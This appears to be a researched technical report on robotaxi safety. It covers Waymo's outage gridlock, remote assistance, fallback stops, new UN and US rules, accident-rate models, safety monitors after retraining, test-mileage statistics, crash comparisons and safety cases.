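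These cars had no reported sensor failure. Waymo designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers contributed to congestion, but Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals.

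The figure of 7,000 is hard to interpret because Waymo doesn't say how many cars got stuck or how long they waited. If only 1 percent of encounters with a dark signal had ended in a long wait, about 70 cars would have held up traffic, many of them at busy intersections.

As the outage continued, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional outages so that the cars could cross dark intersections more decisively, and promised to improve its emergency procedures and expand its training for first responders.

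Sending cars information about the outage makes sense, because it reduces their need to request confirmation at each light. But Waymo introduced those confirmations as a safety precaution in its early days. Whether the cars can do without them depends on how often remote staff corrected a wrong decision, and Waymo hasn't published that.

A power outage affects every car in the area at once, much as fog affects every camera on a car. An earthquake would be worse because it could combine dark traffic signals with debris and an overloaded mobile network. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand some proof that companies can handle one.

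### What a remote employee can do

"Remote assistance" sounds like driving by remote control, but it usually isn't. A British paper from October 2026, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, sorts remote support into four kinds:

- Remote termination disables the automated driving features until someone lifts the order.
- Remote fleet management means observing the cars without driving them.
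- Remote assistance gives the system information while it continues to drive.
- Remote driving puts a distant person in charge of the driving itself.

Tandon and colleagues report that one robotaxi company told US lawmakers its remote assistants can confirm that a traffic light is dark or suggest a way around an obstacle, but the car still controls its own steering and braking. Tandon and colleagues also mention a team of 70 remote operators on duty at any time.

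Remote help works for a car that is waiting, but it is too slow for one that is making a dangerous mistake. In the Cruise crash, the car began to pull over 1.83 seconds after the impact. Remote staff in Arizona connected within 5 seconds of the impact, with slightly delayed video and audio. Someone who connected at 5 seconds and needed 2 more to understand the scene would have had less than 2 seconds to act before the car stopped by itself.

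Seeing a crash does not guarantee a useful response either. One remote operator saw the pedestrian on the hood and heard the bumps, but Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called emergency services. A bystander called them, and when the crew arrived, they used the car's voice connection to ask the remote staff to keep the car still.

Remote driving allows more direct intervention, but it depends even more on the network. At 30 km/h, a car travels 4 meters during a delay of half a second. If the connection fails completely, the car again needs a fallback that works without outside help.

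Staffing sets another limit. Suppose ten employees each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, 12 requests arrive each minute and waits are short. If an outage raises this to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front of the queue. Once demand returns to normal, clearing the backlog takes another 19 minutes. A waiting car might not send more requests, which limits the queue, but it can block other robotaxis and cause them to ask for help.

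Hiring enough remote staff for the worst day would leave most of them idle on other days. A company can also help cars in intersections first, or have cars wait where they don't block anyone. The British paper suggests that regulators may need to set requirements for how a system performs when the expected remote support isn't available.

### A proposal for cars that cooperate

Tandon and colleagues argue that better stopping places alone won't solve the problem. They want cars to recognize police officers and other people with authority, understand gestures and spoken instructions, and accept remote guidance. An officer could then wave a stranded robotaxi out of an ambulance's way.

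Their evidence is a table of 11 incidents from news reports, a legislative hearing and city records. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin, several cars pulled over in severe weather but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, a robotaxi there obstructed an ambulance crew on the way to a mass shooting. These incidents show that a stop can cause harm without a collision. Statistics that count only the robotaxi's crashes won't include a delayed ambulance.

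The table can't show how often this happens. Five of the 11 entries come from the same hearing, one concerns a food delivery robot, and Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that companies and agencies report such incidents inconsistently. Four entries also describe cars that moved when they should have stayed put. In one, a car drove away from police officers, and in another, cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires.

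The fourth is the Cruise crash, which the paper's text also cites as an example of a harmful stop. Exponent's timeline contradicts this: the initial stop lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the dragging began when the car moved again.

Tandon and colleagues ran no experiment, but they cite a neural network that recognized traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 percent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds per decision. It was tested under controlled conditions with a fixed set of gestures. On the road, smoke or darkness could hide the officer, and the car would have to tell an officer from a passerby who is waving. Tandon and colleagues recognize this problem and propose giving the planner an estimate of both the gesture's meaning and the person's authority.

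### Why a simple stop may still be the best default

Recognizing a gesture, like pulling over, requires perception, so a car whose perception has just failed may not be able to do it. Braking in the lane requires less perception and is easier for engineers to test and for other drivers to predict. A more elaborate fallback may get the car to a better place to stop, but it also creates more opportunities for a hidden error to cause harm.

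Driving slowly doesn't remove this risk. A car moving at 5 km/h can stop within a meter if it detects someone ahead, but that short stopping distance doesn't protect a person the car is already touching. The Cruise car never exceeded 7.7 mph (about 12 km/h) while dragging the pedestrian.

The best argument against always stopping is that the right response depends on what triggered the fallback. *Enabling safe adoption of automated vehicles through best practice*, from BSI, the British standards body, raises the need to consider the triggering event when choosing a maneuver. After a collision, the car should stay where it is until someone has checked around and under it, unless staying exposes people to a greater danger, such as an approaching train. If a camera fails without a collision, the car can use its last trusted picture to clear a junction before it stops. If a traffic light is out,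 the car may still have a good view of the road, so it has much less reason to stop and wait.

This is harder to build than a single rule, and it fails if the car misidentifies the trigger, as Cruise's software did. A simple stop is therefore a sensible default when the trigger is unclear, except in places where stopping is known to be dangerous. Those exceptions rely on maps, so they also need a check against map errors.

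### What the rules require

International rules are changing but leave much of this choice to manufacturers. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, describes one as a Global Technical Regulation that participating countries have to put into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, lets a country approve a type of vehicle and other participating countries recognize that approval.

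Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations notified the participating countries of the draft on July 30, 2026, and gave them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or chosen not to apply it yet.

The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate than "minimal". If a system relies on a user to take over and the user doesn't respond, the car must put itself in this condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements specify when a car must do this, but not how or where it must end up. Under the proposed guidance, the car should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. The guidance's examples of acceptable end states range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest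 parking spot.

Flexibility is reasonable here because no single stopping place suits every failure, but it means the manufacturer has to justify its choice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on safety management, a documented safety argument and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

Monitoring may miss some unsafe stops. *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting rules from the standards organization SAE, notes that their text doesn't require a report when a car completes its fallback but stops in an unsafe place. The text also doesn't define an unsafe place. A robotaxi that stops in an intersection could therefore count as a successful fallback, though other reporting duties might apply if someone hit it. In September, Britain submitted a paper with open questions about how to define the stopped condition, assess its risk and deal with the car afterward.

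The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which was updated in March 2026 and remains in force.

In the United States, NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving systems, which is voluntary. The agency asked for comments on July 31, 2026, and plans to accept them for a year. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the update may include chapters on remote assistance, behavior after a crash and interaction with emergency crews, all of which went wrong in the incidents above.

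California has more direct control because companies need its permission to operate. The DMV issues permits for driverless cars. It suspended Cruise's permits, and it barred Waymo from freeways after Waymo's cars entered closed lanes. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether companies may charge for rides. Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, also lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area. From July 1, 2026, it requires companies to redirect their fleets within two minutes of such a message.

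## From component error rates to accident rates

A detector that misses a pedestrian in 10 percent of frames, at ten frames a second, produces 3,600 misses for every hour that a pedestrian is in view. Hardly any of them can cause an accident. The car first has to meet a hazard, a situation in which it will hit something unless it brakes or steers. Perception then has to miss the hazard for longer than the car's margin allows, and the monitors, backup channels and fallbacks have to fail too. The accident rate is therefore a product:

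accident rate = h · m · s

Here h is the number of hazards per hour, m the probability that perception misses a hazard for too long, and s the probability that all the other safeguards then fail. If a car has to brake for a pedestrian twice an hour, m is 1 in 10,000 and s is 1 in 100, it will average one accident in 500,000 hours. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) cites a German figure that a car must have fewer than one accident in 100,000 hours to match the average human driver.

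Ordinary test results don't give m or s. A detector's average miss rate comes mostly from harmless frames, and the detector may do much worse in hazardous situations, which often arise because someone is hard to see. As with backup channels, engineers have to measure s in cases that perception missed.

### A model of hazards that come and go

Popov and colleagues built a model that calculates accident probabilities from such numbers. A hazard in their model is a temporary situation that requires braking, such as a vehicle ahead slowing down. It begins at a random time and ends whether or not the car has noticed it. Perception either detects it at once or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard can resolve itself (the vehicle ahead speeds up again), cause an accident, or be detected late. Even a hazard detected on time can end in an accident if the driving policy, which here covers both planning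 and the safety monitors, responds wrongly.

At any moment the car is in one of eight states, defined by its location (in an intersection or between intersections), its speed (above or below 54 km/h) and whether it faces a hazard. Accidents above 54 km/h count as serious and the rest as minor.

The rates at which the car moves between these states come from a private dataset of people driving on multi-lane roads at up to 80 km/h. Popov and colleagues treated any braking of at least 2 m/s² as a response to a hazard. They took the length of perception failures from their earlier work, in which an overlooked hazard stays overlooked for an average of 0.8 seconds in fast driving between intersections and 2.9 seconds in slow driving within them. They had no data on how often a late detection ends in an accident, so they tried a range of values.

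The table gives accident probabilities after 9,100 hours, a little over a year of nonstop driving.

| Assumed failures | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 in 1,000 hazards, policy is perfect | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Perception overlooks 1 in 10,000 hazards, policy is perfect | About 0.01% | About 0.01% |
| Perception is perfect, policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ | 1.2% | Just over 2% |

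When perception could fail in only one kind of situation, failures in fast driving between intersections added the most to the risk of a serious accident. In slow driving, failures in intersections added more risk than failures between them. Popov and colleagues would therefore improve perception for fast driving between intersections first, then for fast driving through them.

### Why the driving policy dominated

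In their last ten experiments, Popov and colleagues combined perception and policy failures. The results fell into two groups, with policy failure rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Perception was also worse in the riskier group, but a tenfold difference in perception within the safer group had no visible effect. They concluded that the failure rate of the policy, including its safety monitors, largely determines the car's safety.

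This finding depends heavily on the numbers chosen in the paper. The paper describes the gap between policy and perception failures as two orders of magnitude, but its figures for serious accidents, 1.2 and 0.1 percent, differ by a factor of 12. The two inputs are also different kinds of quantity. Perception fails with some probability per hazard, while the policy fails at a rate that applies for as long as any hazard lasts. The model does not show that the values in the table are equally hard to achieve.

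Late detection is also almost harmless in the model. In the last ten experiments, no accident can happen before perception detects the hazard. After detection, the policy fails at a rate of at most 10⁻³. If this is a rate per hour, like the model's other rates, a hazard that lasts five seconds after a late detection causes an accident about 1.4 times in a million. In the stopping example, however, a 0.6-second delay was enough for the car to hit the pedestrian at 27 km/h.

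Suppose instead that one overlooked hazard in 1,000 caused an accident. A car that met 100 hazards an hour and overlooked 1 in 10,000 would overlook 91 in 9,100 hours. Its chance of an accident in that time would be about 9 percent, well above the model's roughly 3 percent for policy failures. One of the published experiments is consistent with this. When Popov and colleagues allowed accidents to happen before a late detection, making the policy ten times as reliable cut the risk of a serious accident only from 1.8 to 0.6 percent.

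The model helps identify which numbers developers need to measure, including the chance that a late detection ends in an accident. It doesn't show that perception matters less than planning. Popov and colleagues recommend the model mainly for early design, when engineers decide how reliable each part of the car must be.

### When a better driver makes the monitor worse

Engineers would save a lot of testing if they could measure a monitor separately from the software it watches. They would count how often the driving software creates a hazard, measure the share of hazards that the monitor resolves (its coverage), and calculate

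accident rate = hazard rate · (1 − coverage)

Retraining the driving software can change the monitor's coverage as well as the hazard rate, even if the monitor stays the same, because coverage depends on which hazards the software creates. Developers would therefore need to measure both again after retraining.

Suppose the driving software creates 100 hazards per million kilometers. In 90 of them a vehicle has stopped ahead, and the monitor prevents 99 percent of those accidents. In the other ten a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the monitor prevents only 20 percent. Its coverage, the share of all hazards it keeps from becoming accidents, is 91 percent, and 8.9 accidents remain. Retraining then removes 80 of the stopped-vehicle hazards and none of the pedestrian ones. Hazards fall by 80 percent, but coverage drops to about 60 percent and 8.1 accidents remain. An engineer who still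 assumed 91 percent coverage would expect 1.8. If retraining also added two pedestrian hazards, there would be 9.7 accidents, more than the original 8.9.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) produced this effect in the CARLA simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They saved a neural network at five stages of its training and had each version drive through 2,400 scenarios without a monitor. Then they replayed the drives with a lidar-based monitor that had no learned parts, letting it brake during the last two seconds before each crash. The replay shows whether the monitor would have prevented that crash. If they had driven the scenarios again with the monitor on, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the hazard.

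The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

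The fifth version clearly drove better than the second without the monitor, but with it, the fifth crashed more often in all four kinds of traffic. Reusing the second version's coverage would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39 percent.

The cars in this experiment crashed every few kilometers, and Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that the effect is common in real vehicles. The monitor made every version safer, although the setup guaranteed this because the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. The experiment shows that a monitor does not always keep its coverage when the network changes. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the network and the monitor together after every change, which is much more work.

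### How many accident-free hours are enough

Developers could skip the components and measure the accident rate of the whole car. If accidents happen at a constant rate λ, the probability of having none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below λ, they need enough hours for this probability to fall to 5 percent:

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For a rate of one accident per 100,000 hours, that means driving about 300,000 hours without an accident. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would need 300 days to do this. If one accident happens, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours.

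Deaths are much rarer than accidents in general, so measuring how often they happen takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, estimated that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would take test fleets decades or even centuries. Waymo has since passed the lower end of that mileage range, but it did so while carrying passengers rather than in testing beforehand.

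The formula ignores everything engineers knew about the car before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adds that knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only what they can defend, such as being 80 percent confident that the accident rate is at most one in a million hours. The method then assumes the least favorable beliefs that fit this statement. Here that means an 80 percent chance that the rate is exactly one in a million and a 20 percent chance that it is just above the limit of one in 100,000. After T accident-free hours, the confidence that the car meets the limit is

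0.8·e^(−T/1,000,000) / (0.8·e^(−T/1,000,000) + 0.2·e^(−T/100,000))

Confidence reaches 95 percent after about 173,000 hours instead of 300,000. The saving depends entirely on the initial 80 percent confidence, which has to come from design analysis, simulation and earlier tests.

### What old miles are worth after a change

Both calculations assume that nothing changes during the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict rule that test driving supports a reliability claim only for the software version that was tested. Under this rule, a company that updates its cars every few weeks would never finish the 300,000 hours. Counting all earlier driving in full would be too generous, since an update can introduce new faults.

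Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate a value in between for a car that has driven in a city through the winter and must now be shown to be safe in summer. They assume 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because summer has fewer difficult combinations of rain, darkness and traffic. In their example, the car has completed 200 summer scenarios without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the guaranteed confidence in the car from 84.4 to 89.9 percent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Beyond that, winter driving adds little, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is no more dangerous.

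This example changes only the season. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave the harder case of software updates to future work. The experiment by Terrosi and colleagues shows that the car as a whole could be worse with a retrained network, even if an engineer has good reason to believe that the network drives better than the old one.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 that human drivers would have had in the same areas. It also calculates that they had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

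Waymo's crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. The adjustment can't explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers, because Waymo's rate of crashes in which an airbag inflated was also 82 percent lower, and that comparison wasn't adjusted for unreported crashes.

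Outside researchers have found similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

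One objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so they have fewer people aboard to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that the car was empty in 52 percent of driverless crashes from several companies. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless ones and 66 percent of the human ones. Leaving out the empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44 percent, which closed about 42 percent of the gap. These percentages measure the severity of crashes, not their frequency. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, which seems a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain most of its result.

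The comparison group also includes drunk and tired drivers in old cars. For a stricter test, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that compared its cars with human-driven ones from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims.

Other gaps are harder to fill. Waymo's analysis leaves out freeways, where its cars drove into closed lanes, and none of its current cities gets much snow. Its cars also haven't driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* quotes Koopman as saying this will take a billion miles. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody else can calculate their crash rates.

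Waymo also pools crash data from every software version it has used. If a new version drove 10 million miles before being replaced, it would have about seven injury crashes at the average rate. At that rate, it would still have ten or more by chance about one time in seven, so someone looking only at the crash count could easily miss a version that was 50 percent more dangerous.

### Why crash counts can't isolate the fallbacks

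Waymo's 182 injury crashes reflect the combined effects of perception, planning, safety margins and fallbacks. The fallbacks could have prevented 300 crashes and caused 5, or prevented 10 and caused 30, and the total could still be 182. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need data from a comparable fleet with the fallbacks switched off, and no responsible company would put one on the road.

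The types of crash offer only a hint about whether unnecessary braking by a monitor causes collisions. Rear-end collisions fell by 48 percent, compared with 96 percent for collisions between vehicles at intersections, and they make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. In the more severe rear-end crashes that Jang analyzed, the driverless car was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit someone else. Unnecessary braking could produce this pattern, but so could inattentive drivers hitting cars that had stopped normally at red lights. Jang's data don't point to abrupt braking as the cause. Waymo's count also leaves out crashes that don't involve contact with its cars, such as when two drivers collide while swerving around a stopped robotaxi.

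The car's own logs are more informative, but a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how analysts can use data recorded before the monitor intervened to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not. The result depends on how they simulate the other road users, who might have braked or swerved.

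Logs also need to record whether each of a monitor's mistakes was a false alarm or a miss. Suppose a monitor made four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, ten of which involved real danger. It caught all ten dangers if the mistakes were all false alarms, but only six if they were all misses. Salako and Muhammad show that when the log doesn't distinguish the two, even an analyst who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

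### Safety cases

No single kind of evidence is enough, so developers combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, gives reviewers a structure for examining this evidence and encourages developers to include evidence from real operation.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a conventional program that prepares camera images for a neural network stays under ISO 26262, while the network itself falls under ISO/PAS 8800. Work on the network begins with a safety argument and a set of requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources of those requirements, including a definition of the inputs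 the network must handle and any weaknesses found in operation.

The next table sketches part of a safety case for a driverless car.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception rarely misses a hazard for too long | Tests on labeled recordings from the whole operational design domain | The recordings lack some rare situations |
| The monitor catches most of those misses | Replays of recorded hazards with the monitor on | Engineers have retrained the detector since |
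| The fallback brings the car to a safe place | Simulation and track tests | The map is wrong, or traffic can't avoid the stopped car |
| The car crashes less often than human drivers | Fleet crash data | Most of the miles come from older software |

In Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, the entries in the last column are called defeaters, and developers must address them explicitly. Otherwise, a safety case can look complete even when two of its claims rest on the same untested assumption, for example that the detector and the monitor fail independently.

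Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is ready for the road, and later checks that decision against crash data. This order makes sense because crash data arrive too late to protect the new version's first passengers. The release decision therefore rests mostly on component tests and simulation, so engineers should repeat the monitor's replays after retraining a detector, even if the detector's own scores have improved.
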